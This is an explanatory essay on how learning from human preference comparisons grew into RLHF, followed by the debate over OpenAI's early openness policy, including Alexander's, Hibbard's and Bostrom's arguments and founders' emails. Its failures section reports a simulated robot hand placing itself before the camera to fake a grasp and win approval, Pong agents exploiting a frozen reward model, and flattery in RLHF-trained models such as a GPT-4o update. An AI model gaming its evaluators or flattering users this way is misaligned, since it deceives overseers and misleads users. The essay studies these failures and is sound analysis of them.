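This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

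Training adjusts the reward model to make its predictions fit people's choices. The error, or loss, on one comparison is

loss = −[μ(A) × ln P(A preferred) + μ(B) × ln P(B preferred)]

Here μ records the person's answer. If the person chose A, then μ(A) = 1 and μ(B) = 0. If the person called it a tie, both are ½. The software discards comparisons that the person answered with "can't tell". The total loss is the sum over all remaining comparisons.

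Suppose, for simplicity, that each clip has three steps. The reward model gives clip A rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so R(A) = 1.2. It gives clip B 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so R(B) = 0.2. Then

P(A preferred) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22) = 0.73

If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses B, which the model gave a probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. In that case, training raises the rewards for what happens in B and lowers them for what happens in A. If the totals move to 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, the predicted probability of B rises to 0.45 and the loss falls to 0.80. The model still favours A slightly, and other comparisons will change its estimates further.

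Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. In the example, the probability of B becomes 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.29. No choice then has a predicted probability below 5%, which stops one mistaken click from having an enormous effect on training.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding the same amount to the reward for every step in both leaves the probability unchanged. The researchers therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread before the agent used them.

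#### Results on robots and Atari games

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a score. The researchers hid the score from the agent and used it only to measure the results. They also had to remove less obvious clues. In the Atari games, they blacked out the on-screen score. In the robot tasks, a run normally ends when the robot falls over, which could tell the agent that falling is bad. They removed those endings and instead used penalties that the agent had to learn about.

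The experiments tested three ways of training. In the first, people compared clips. In the second, a program compared them and always preferred the clip with the higher true score. The third was ordinary reinforcement learning with full access to the score.

The agents learned eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. With 700 comparisons, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better than agents that had the real score, perhaps because the learned reward gave more useful guidance along the way. A person's comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program, depending on the task, except on the ant task. There, people were told to prefer clips in which the ant stood upright, and this helped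 more than the program's comparisons did.

The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human comparisons each. The results varied by game:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 comparisons by the program were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on the program's comparisons eventually came near that level, but more slowly. With human comparisons, the Qbert agent never got past the first level.
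- In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents improved a good deal but never caught up.
- In Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons worked better than the real score. An agent rarely overtakes another car by accident, so it has little to learn from at first. People gave it credit for getting closer.

In most games, training on human comparisons worked about as well as training on the same number of comparisons from the program, or slightly worse. It often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer of the program's comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the human comparisons may have been less effective because people made mistakes, different contractors judged differently, and they worked at uneven rates. These results are rough because each human result comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five.

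The contractors in these experiments followed instructions rather than their personal tastes. The instructions told them what to look for in each task, such as movement to the right for the hopper and shooting enemy ships in BeamRider. The experiments therefore tested whether comparisons can convey a goal that the researchers already understood, but not whether the method can discover what people want when nobody has worked it out.

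A smaller set of experiments was closer to the intended use because the tasks had no existing score. The hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and offered videos as evidence. They also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. It worked, but OpenAI judged the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

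The paper's main advance was to reduce the human effort needed, since other researchers had already trained simpler systems on human ratings and comparisons. In the June 2017 version, Christiano and colleagues reported that people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, and in the conference abstract they put the share at about 0.1%. The June figure fits the Atari experiments better, because each comparison covered two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of a training run of 50 million. A run with 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing, so reducing human feedback further would save little money.

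#### Failures

The method probably failed on Qbert because a clip of one or two seconds was too short for people to tell what was happening. Clips still worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks, where the researchers tested both. Choosing pairs of clips on which the reward models disagreed sometimes gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

Another failure matters more for safety. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same movements. As an agent's behaviour changes, it gets into situations that nobody has judged, where the reward model's predictions may be wrong, and it then optimises those wrong predictions. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

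The second failure happened while people were still giving feedback. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. The fix depended on someone noticing the problem, so it would not help with tasks where people cannot recognise a bad result, such as checking long computer code that they do not understand.

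The method therefore replaces a formula for the goal with a prediction of what evaluators will approve of. This is an improvement when people can easily recognise success but cannot write a formula for it, as with the backflip. It only partly solves the problem of scalable oversight, because it reduces the number of judgements people have to make but does not make difficult judgements easier.

### What became of the method

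In August 2017 OpenAI released RL-Teacher, its code for the method, which included a reward predictor, an example agent and a web page for giving feedback. Excluding the agents, it was under 1,000 lines long. OpenAI later applied the technique to language. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on human preferences and then trained models to summarise text, with people comparing two summaries instead of two clips. The general approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as the main way of fine-tuning large language models before release, and credits Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard version. The same survey reports that models trained this way still revealed private information, stated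 falsehoods, showed political bias and told users what they wanted to hear. Telling users what they want to hear is similar to the robot hand's behaviour, since an answer can win approval without being right. It was still a problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

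## Why was open release said to make AI safer, and what were the objections?

OpenAI's founders argued that AI would be safer if many people had it than if one company did. Altman and Musk made this case in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy on the day OpenAI launched. Six days later, Scott Alexander replied that publishing powerful AI would mostly help the least careful developers.

### The case Altman and Musk made

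Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. According to excerpts in Alexander's essay, Altman expected that it would, but said it would be "open source and useable by everyone" and not just by Google. People could also adapt it without sharing the results. Altman's promise went further than the written announcement, which only encouraged researchers to publish.

Levy then asked whether this would give power to a "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated the question quite a bit. Altman answered that humanity restrains its bad members because most people are good and can act together, and that many AIs could stop an occasional bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

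Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. AI that surpasses human ability is likely to arrive.
2. If one company or person has the only such AI, nobody else can stop it when it goes wrong or its owner misuses it.
3. Open release would give many people AIs of similar power.
4. These people would be able to control their AIs.
5. Most people are good, so their AIs together could contain those of the few who are not.

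Open release would therefore make the world safer.

In the exchanges Alexander quotes, Altman and Musk say little about whether owners could control their AIs, or whether those AIs would be equally powerful. Musk came closest to addressing these questions when he said it would be good to tie AI to individual human will "to the degree that you can". Much of the later argument was about these two assumptions.

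In *OpenAI technical goals*, OpenAI (2016) also wrote that it was building AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to share its "plans and capabilities along the way". The case for sharing this information is different from the case for releasing code, because governments and other laboratories can prepare for a powerful system without its code if they know it is coming.

### Alexander's reply

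Alexander began with an alternative history set in the 1920s. A group of rich and educated people worry that one country will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from a Model T engine and post the instructions to every household. This prevents any country from monopolising the bomb, but a bomb built slightly wrong destroys half the planet, and within a week somebody makes that mistake.

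Alexander thought OpenAI was making the same mistake by worrying about who would use superhuman AI before anyone knew how to control it. If Dr. Evil managed to use a superhuman AI, Alexander wrote, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any usable control over the first such system would be more than they had a right to expect.

Alexander therefore replaced Dr. Evil with Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but would beat the careful Dr. Good in any fair race. He had hoped the race would not be fair, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good. Dr. Good could then work out how to build a superhuman AI and leave it switched off until after years of tests. But if Dr. Good published the plans, Dr. Amoral could download them and run the system immediately.

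Publication lets "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research", however careful everyone else is. Altman's point that most people are good doesn't answer this objection, because good people can punish or restrain a criminal but may be unable to reverse an accident.

The plan would still work if AI improved slowly, because many people would have similar systems and could adjust them until they behaved well. Alexander doubted that progress would be slow. On an imaginary scale of intelligence, based on how much evolution each level took, he put worms at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. The last tenth of a point separates a species that lions often ate from one that has to protect lions from poachers. He suspected that once researchers had the few principles needed to build an AI as intelligent as a cow, they could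 get most of the way to human intelligence by simulating more neurons. In such a rapid rise, known as a hard takeoff, little time would pass between the first useful AI and AI that nobody could control, so it would hardly matter how many people had a copy.

Alexander chose the numbers in the scale himself, as an illustration. He argued that the benefits of openness were too unclear to justify the risk of a hard takeoff, so his conclusion does not require one to be certain.

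The outcome depends on how fast AI takes off and how hard it is to control. Alexander discusses three of the four combinations below, and the top-right entry is an inference from his reasoning.

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Open release works as Altman and Musk hoped | Careless users cause accidents, but others have time to respond |
| **Hard takeoff** | The first user gains enormous power, and publication may help Dr. Evil become that user | The first careless developer loses control before anyone can respond |

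### Alexander's doubts about a monopoly

Alexander also asked what exactly the founders were afraid of, and went through several possibilities.

One company might control software that everyone needs, as Microsoft once did with Windows. People feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google overtook it and others wrote free alternatives. If a company did become too powerful, the government could regulate it or break it up. AI might also make the rich richer, but software costs almost nothing to copy, and he did not think the rich having better AI was nearly as bad as human extinction.

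The remaining fear was that a company's AI might become stronger than the government. It would have to overtake the government very quickly, because a government would notice a company a quarter as powerful as itself. In such a hard takeoff, giving everyone an AI would not keep people safe. If the AI also stayed under its owner's control, a malicious owner like Dr. Evil would be a real danger, and research should not be shared with him.

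This last argument is the best, because it makes the founders' most serious scenario a reason for secrecy. The comparison with Windows is weaker. An operating system cannot do scientific research or plan strategy for its owner, so a company with the only advanced AI might be much harder to catch up with than Microsoft was. Alexander also compared how bad the outcomes would be without estimating how likely they were. Even if rule by one company is far better than extinction, it could deserve more attention if it is much more likely.

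He ended less sure than this suggests. Altman, Musk and Thiel knew the arguments about AI risk, and he hoped they knew something he didn't. People in the field had told him that competition was growing more intense and that careless teams were moving fast. He thought OpenAI might be a desperate attempt by a Dr. Good to catch up with help from academics and open-source programmers. If so, he hoped it would take safety research seriously and have some process for holding back dangerous results.

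The word "safely" in the original announcement had left room for that, but the version Alexander quoted did not include it. OpenAI's position was also more flexible than Altman's answers to Levy suggested. In March 2016 Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, quoted an OpenAI researcher in the discussion thread *Getting the word out about the petition* (Hibbard, 2016). When asked about an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, the researcher had said "we'd have to talk about it". The researcher also said that OpenAI shared its work by default but was "not obligated to share everything".

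### Answers to Alexander

The petition in that thread was *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, by Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues, which called for people to develop and deploy advanced AI openly. Its first author, Bill Hibbard, was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written about AI ethics. Krakovna objected that the petition combined two demands. She supported transparency about how AI works and what people use it for, but thought that releasing the code of advanced AI would be dangerous, because it might have bugs that did harm when ordinary users ran it, or lack protection against bad actors.

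Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, responded the next day to both Krakovna and Alexander. He expected a slow takeoff for three reasons:

- The first human-level AI will need computing power that only a few institutions have, and the winner of the race will already be using it fairly efficiently. This leaves little room for a sudden jump.
- Intelligence also depends on knowledge. A system has to interact with the world to get more of it, which takes time.
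- Larger brains need more connections per neuron. Across mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of ten thousand, the network diameter, a measure of how many steps separate one neuron from another, stays at about 2.6. If AI works similarly, adding neurons will become harder and harder.

The last point contradicts Alexander's suggestion that researchers could simply add more neurons. But both arguments apply claims about brains to computers without showing that the comparison holds.

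Hibbard also argued that the need for computing power would make secret projects easy to find. Dr. Amoral could download the plans but would still need a huge and conspicuous computer, which governments could detect and shut down if public opinion pushed them to. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he added that data matters more than algorithms. He cited Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who had said that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so.

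Hibbard supported openness but rejected the founders' picture of many equal AIs. He expected a few large ones, because an intelligent system earns money, which pays for more intelligence. He most feared that their owners would use them to manipulate people, for example by slipping persuasion into ordinary conversation. Alexander had said that governments could regulate companies that used AI to exploit people, but Hibbard thought something so complicated would be ideal for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators. He thought people could resist manipulation only if they knew what the systems were for.

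He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good. Volkswagen had secretly programmed its cars to cheat on emissions tests, and trade secrecy had helped it hide the code. This is a fair objection to Alexander, who gives Dr. Good the power to decide in secret when an AI is safe. But it supports inspection more than open release, because a regulator could have read Volkswagen's code without Volkswagen publishing it. Inspecting code also reveals much less about what a neural network does, because most of its behaviour comes from training.

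Ben Goertzel, Hibbard's co-author and a co-founder of the open-source AI project OpenCog, made a different argument in *Transparent AGI* (Goertzel, 2016). He accepted that a finished AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group than with everyone. But he thought open development would produce a better AGI in the first place, because more kinds of people would work on it and commercial goals would not bias them. A small altruistic group could still take the public code and improve its own version.

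Goertzel argued that secrecy makes sense only if AGI depends on one simple trick. If it comes from many components that people improve over years, a company will probably not keep it secret for long, since staff change jobs. He also pointed out that a secret military project could start an arms race. He claimed only that the usual argument for secrecy was too simple, not that his own was decisive. The weakness in his case is that outside contributors may improve an AI's abilities as much as its safety, or more.

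The disagreement comes down to different assumptions:

| Position | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Altman and Musk: many AIs will hold one another in check | Takeoff is slow, owners can control their AIs, and release makes those AIs similarly powerful |
| Alexander: publication helps the careless | Careful developers would otherwise be ahead, they can keep a secret, and a careless one can afford to run what they publish |
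| Hibbard: governments can stop dangerous projects | Advanced AI needs conspicuous resources, and governments everywhere are willing to act |
| Goertzel: open development makes better AGI | AGI has many parts, and outsiders improve its safety more than they speed it up |

Hibbard assumed that only a few institutions would have the computing power to run advanced AI. If so, publishing its code would not put it in most people's hands, which weakens Altman and Musk's argument as well as Alexander's. Alexander's argument is also weaker if careless teams were already ahead, as his contacts told him, because secrecy at OpenAI would not have protected much of a lead.

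### Bostrom on the short and the long term

The most thorough analysis was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which *Global Policy* published in 2017. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practical. He noted that even the most open laboratories could have been more open, since none let outsiders follow its meetings through live cameras and microphones.

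Bostrom thought openness was good in the short term. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so release lets more people use techniques that already exist. The effect would be small because the large companies already published much of their research.

Over a somewhat longer period, openness could slow progress by making research less profitable. A company has less reason to pay for an idea if its competitors can use it for free. This matters most if law or custom forces everyone to be open. Other companies' incentives change less when one laboratory chooses openness for altruistic reasons, as OpenAI said it was doing. In one economic model, charitable research drives out so much commercial research that growth falls, but Bostrom's best guess was that an altruistic laboratory would speed up AI, especially if it did basic research. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm for the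 time being. Self-driving cars, for instance, might prevent many of the 1.2 million road deaths a year.

He added that openness has selfish advantages. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that wants the best young researchers has a reason to let them publish.

Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems in the long term. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

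If openness speeds up AI, people will have less time to solve the control problem. Safety research would not speed up as much, because most of it is already public. Faster progress would also bring benefits sooner. About 1% of the world's population dies each year, so even a short delay matters a lot to someone who mainly cares about people alive today. Advanced AI might also prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war. Bostrom considered all these effects fairly weak, since one lab's openness would not change the speed of progress much.

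He was more worried about how close the race would be. Laboratories with the same algorithms differ only in their computers and data, so more of them would be near the front when superhuman AI became possible. This could leave less time for safety even if AI arrived no sooner.

### How publication shortens a lead

Some safety work may be possible only after the AI exists. Bostrom gave the example of control measures that take six months to design, build and test on a finished system. The developer has time for this only if no careless rival finishes its own system in those six months.

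Suppose a leading laboratory has just built an AGI. Its nearest rival needs seven more months to discover the same methods and then three months to train its own system, so the lead is ten months. Apart from Bostrom's six months, these numbers are invented. If the leader publishes, the rival can skip the time it would have spent on discovery:

| What the leader does | When the rival finishes | Compared with the six months needed |
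|---|---|---|
| Keeps the methods secret | 7 + 3 = month 10 | 4 months to spare |
| Publishes the code after four months | 4 + 3 = month 7 | 1 month to spare |
| Publishes only a paper at once, which takes the rival two months to reproduce | 2 + 3 = month 5 | 1 month short |
| Publishes the code at once | 0 + 3 = month 3 | 3 months short |
| Has published code throughout development, so that the rival trains alongside it | Month 0 | 6 months short |

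If the rival is careless, the leader in the last three rows has to either release an AI that it has not finished making safe or let the rival go first. Even if the leader is as careful as before, it no longer has time to finish the safety work first.

In this example, the secret methods are worth only seven months, yet they determine whether the leader can finish. This also casts doubt on how Hibbard used Ng's estimate, because he considered a lead of about a year a small advantage, hardly worth protecting.

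Publication could also shorten the safety work. If outside researchers helped the leader finish in three months instead of six, it could publish its code at once and still be done by the time the rival caught up. Publishing only the safety problem and the proposed solutions might attract the same help while giving up less of the lead. The case for publishing the code therefore depends largely on how much outsiders can contribute without seeing it.

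Having more rivals also makes it more likely that at least one will skip the safety work. If each has an independent 10% chance of skipping it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9² = 19% with two rivals and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% with ten. Bostrom argued, without numbers, that a large enough group will probably include someone willing to go ahead without safeguards, and that a larger group will find it harder to agree not to.

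A lead can be useful even if a safe AI takes no longer to develop than an unsafe one. If the safe AI runs a hundred times slower, a developer that is far ahead, unlike one in a close race, can accept the handicap while it looks for something better or negotiates limits on unsafe AI.

None of this shows that OpenAI's publications in 2016 and 2017 were dangerous. The table applies to the final stage, and Bostrom noted that if advanced AI was still far off, methods published at the time would spread widely before that stage anyway. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* charged that OpenAI had already worsened the race by becoming a credible rival to DeepMind and sharing its results.

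### Would openness prevent a monopoly?

Bostrom agreed with Altman and Musk that a closer race would make one developer less likely to take all the benefits of AI. He quoted Musk, who had told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". But he pointed out that openness could also help a small group win.

If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, which favours governments and rich companies. Someone who trusts them more than an unknown laboratory may welcome this, but power would still be far from equal.

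If progress depends on ideas instead, openness helps small groups. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas. A researcher has each idea at an average rate of *r* per year, so the probability of having a particular idea within *y* years is

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

For a team of *n* researchers it is

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

A lone researcher has all *k* ideas with probability p^k, and the team has them all with probability q^k. The team is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

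If ry = 0.1 and the team has ten people, the lone researcher's chance of finding a given idea (p) is about 0.095 and the team's (q) is about 0.63. If the AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If others have already published two of the ideas, the ratio falls to under 7. A lone researcher or tiny company then has a real chance of making the final discovery. In a hard takeoff, that could give a very small group control of the future, which OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent.

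Even if many AIs emerged, Bostrom doubted that they would protect people. He compared people to the other human species, which gained nothing from competition among *Homo sapiens*. AIs built from the same published code might share a flaw and all fail together. They could also interact in unexpected ways, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. For the founders' plan to work, AIs with different goals would have to compete for human customers, under a government strong enough to make them obey the law.

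Altman's comparison with human society also assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers, which may be false for some technologies. Bostrom imagined an engineered microbe that was cheap to make, could devastate the environment, and was very expensive to guard against. In that case the number of people who mean well hardly matters. The more people who can make the microbe, the more likely it is that somebody will release it.

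Bostrom did think openness could help with control in one way, by bringing in outsiders. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability, because they quickly notice when an AI performs badly. Outsiders may be less biased and more willing to work on safety for its own sake. A very careful group might do better alone, but Bostrom warned that most groups will think they are that careful.

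A promise to share AI's benefits could also reduce the pressure to race. If developers expect to benefit from AI whoever builds it first, they have less reason to cut safety work in order to win. This argument supports OpenAI's hope of wide benefits, though it requires sharing only what AI produces.

On balance, Bostrom thought a closer race would probably increase the risk of a catastrophe that ended humanity's long-term prospects. He was less sure it would be bad for people alive today. Most of them might prefer a good chance of some share in the benefits to a small chance of an enormous share, and openness makes it more likely that many people get a share.

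### What to publish

Openness takes several forms, so a laboratory can publish some things and keep others private. In August 2016, *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) argued that complete openness and complete secrecy would both be very bad. It distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards.

Krakovna and Bostrom gave similar advice on most points:

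| Kind of information | Bostrom | Krakovna |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and algorithms | Good in the short term, but may tighten the race later | Share: rebuilding a system from a paper is hard |
| Source code | The same as for papers | Share some of it, but never everything needed to run an AGI |
| Data | Similar to code, with added privacy concerns | Share |
| Abilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare better, but rivals may race harder | Probably share |
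| Safety techniques | Share, if this does not reveal too much else | No separate advice |
| Goals and governance | Generally share | Probably share |

Bostrom was most confident about sharing safety techniques, which seemed "unambiguously good", with the reservation in the table. He was less sure about sharing information on what AI can do. This information helps governments plan, but he cited a simple model in which developers who know one another's progress take more risks, even if they learn nothing that helps them build AI. Sharing its "plans and capabilities", as OpenAI wished to do, could therefore do harm even if it released no code.

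Bostrom and Krakovna disagreed most about papers. Bostrom treated papers and code together, because both spread the ideas that competitors need. Krakovna thought papers were much safer than code. Researchers often fail to reproduce a neural network's results from its paper, because minor settings and differences between computers can affect them. In the example above, this difficulty gave the leader two months. It would protect the leader less against a large laboratory with its own experts.

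Krakovna wrote that publishing all the code of an AGI would be "extremely unsafe", because anyone with enough computing power could run it and the system might copy itself across the internet. She also thought that publishing none was impractical, since researchers want recognition and need to check one another's work. She suggested that developers publish the objective function, the code that defines what the system is trying to achieve, and withhold the code that works out how to achieve it. People could then judge whether the goal reflected society's values without being able to run the system.

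OpenAI's safety research shows how hard it would be for outsiders to find problems in a system's objective. OpenAI's researchers knew how the boat-racing game awarded points but did not expect the agent they trained to go round in circles. Outsiders might have noticed the problem, but reading an objective is not enough to reveal how an agent will pursue it. Training on human preferences makes this harder, because a reward model's code contains no readable statement of the goal. To examine the goal, outsiders would need the trained reward model and a way to test it on many situations.

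Neither Krakovna nor Bostrom listed trained models as a separate category, which is a large omission for systems based on neural networks. Somebody who has the trained model can use the system straight away, without paying for the training they would still need if they had only the code. In the example, publishing the model would save the rival the last three months too.

Krakovna admitted that it would be difficult to check what a company was really sharing, and harder to force it to share more or less. She proposed that the leading AI companies agree on common guidelines. OpenAI later said on its website that it expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private when there were safety concerns.

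A laboratory could also publish while AI was weak and stop when it became dangerous. Willison (2024) quotes a private reply to Alexander's argument in which Sutskever defended this approach. Bostrom saw its appeal, because early openness has few drawbacks. But a laboratory that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not committed to sharing advanced AI. Its rivals and the public would still have to trust it to share, which open release was supposed to make unnecessary.

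## What did the founders say in private, and how did the policy on openness change?

OpenAI's founders were discussing limits on open release six months before they launched the laboratory. In private they expected to share less as AI became more powerful, and Sutskever gave recruitment as the reason for sharing everything at first. In public they said much more about openness than about its limits.

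The founders' emails came out through Musk's lawsuit and two blog posts that OpenAI published in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order. Both sides chose what to release while arguing about money and control, so a subject that is rare in these emails may still have come up often at OpenAI.

### Altman's plans in 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit.

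Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had this power seemed the safest. Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious how to do that, five people would decide. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He also expected "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

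In June, Altman wanted to spread the benefits of AI widely but leave the hardest decisions to five people, whereas in December he told Levy about AI that everyone could use and adapt.

He returned to the question of dangerous releases in an October email, which Field describes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. He proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first two members and perhaps three more to follow. The board would be the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, so researchers could not do so on their own.

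By 20 November he had turned this into a rule, which he set out in an email. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the requirement. OpenAI (2024) published the email in a post about Musk's wish for a for-profit company. In his answer, Musk neither accepted nor rejected the rule. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator and thought an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit might work better.

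### Did OpenAI adopt the board-consent rule?

The rule is not in OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016. Their eleven pages cover meetings, officers, audits, grants and similar matters, but not the release of technology. A copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI's lawyers sent to California's charity regulator in August 2017. The regulator asked for current bylaws, so the rule was presumably still missing twenty months after the launch.

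The board had ultimate authority over everything OpenAI did. It could have stopped a release it knew about, but the bylaws did not require anyone to ask the board first. Altman had planned a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, with two outsiders to follow, but the form lists Musk, Altman, Christopher Clark as president and Jonathan Levy as secretary and treasurer. It omits Sutskever, the only AI researcher Altman had proposed.

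OpenAI may still have put the rule in its employment contracts or in a board resolution, but the registration papers include neither. We can say only that Altman proposed the rule and that OpenAI left it out of the document he had chosen for it.

In its certificate of incorporation, filed on 8 December 2015, OpenAI committed to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The phrase "when applicable" could allow many exceptions, but the certificate does not specify what dangers would justify one or who would decide.

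In September 2024, OpenAI set up a check much like the one Altman had described by giving a safety committee the power to delay launches. Fortune (2024) reported that the chair was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and that Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 added another safeguard. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), the new company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security questions.

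### The emails of early 2016

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing would not solve the safety problem and might make matters worse. The writer had seen Musk, Altman and others from OpenAI praise open-sourcing in many recent interviews. The email linked to Scott Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

Sutskever answered within the hour and did not dispute Alexander's argument. He agreed that if there was a hard takeoff, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science".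 He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Under Sutskever's definition, a laboratory could publish nothing and still be open, as long as it shared the benefits. His reason for publishing was also unrelated to safety, and he did not use Altman and Musk's argument that many AIs could restrain a dangerous one. However, this evidence comes from one short email in which he was answering a specific objection.

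Brockman told Musk in an email on 21 February that OpenAI's standard offer to new researchers was a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares, and Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million a year before he joined OpenAI. Musk told Brockman to go higher, because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". Researchers also valued the freedom to publish, which cost OpenAI much less than matching these salaries.

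In March a fact-checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman sent Musk a proposed answer, in which he wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits.

The fact-checker also asked whether humanity's best protection against a malicious AI was to put the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible. Brockman repeated the argument that many agents of similar ability could restrain a bad actor, but added that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers". Musk wrote back, "Sounds good."

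Brockman allowed for delaying the release of something dangerous, while Sutskever thought OpenAI could withhold its science more generally. Brockman wrote his answers for a magazine, so by March 2016 he, at least, was not trying to hide that OpenAI might make exceptions to openness.

### Private plans and public statements

| Date | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman expects continuing discussion of what to open-source | OpenAI does not exist yet |
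| November and December 2015 | Altman proposes board consent for dangerous releases | Altman tells Levy that the work will be open source; the announcement encourages researchers to publish |
| January 2016 | Sutskever expects OpenAI to become less open, and Musk agrees | The founders have been promoting open-sourcing in interviews |
| March 2016 | Brockman clears his answers for Wired with Musk | An OpenAI researcher is quoted as saying that it has no obligation to share everything |
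| July and August 2017 | Brockman proposes a for-profit company from 2018 and a government project later | OpenAI tells California that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities" |

On one reading, openness was always a temporary policy. Altman expected exceptions from the beginning and wrote about them when he wasn't responding to critics. OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish but never required it, and its certificate included the qualifier "when applicable". On this reading, Sutskever's email seems to summarize what the founders already thought, and OpenAI was following its plan when it began to withhold models three years later.

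On the other reading, the founders attracted support with a simpler message than the one they believed. Musk told Altman on 8 December 2015 that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent. They exchanged drafts of its opening that day, and both drafts promised to spread AI "as broadly as possible" without mentioning safety. The published post included the word "safely" in its sentence on distribution, but OpenAI deleted the word within days. Someone who read the corrected post and Altman's interview would have had little reason to expect OpenAI to keep its best work private.

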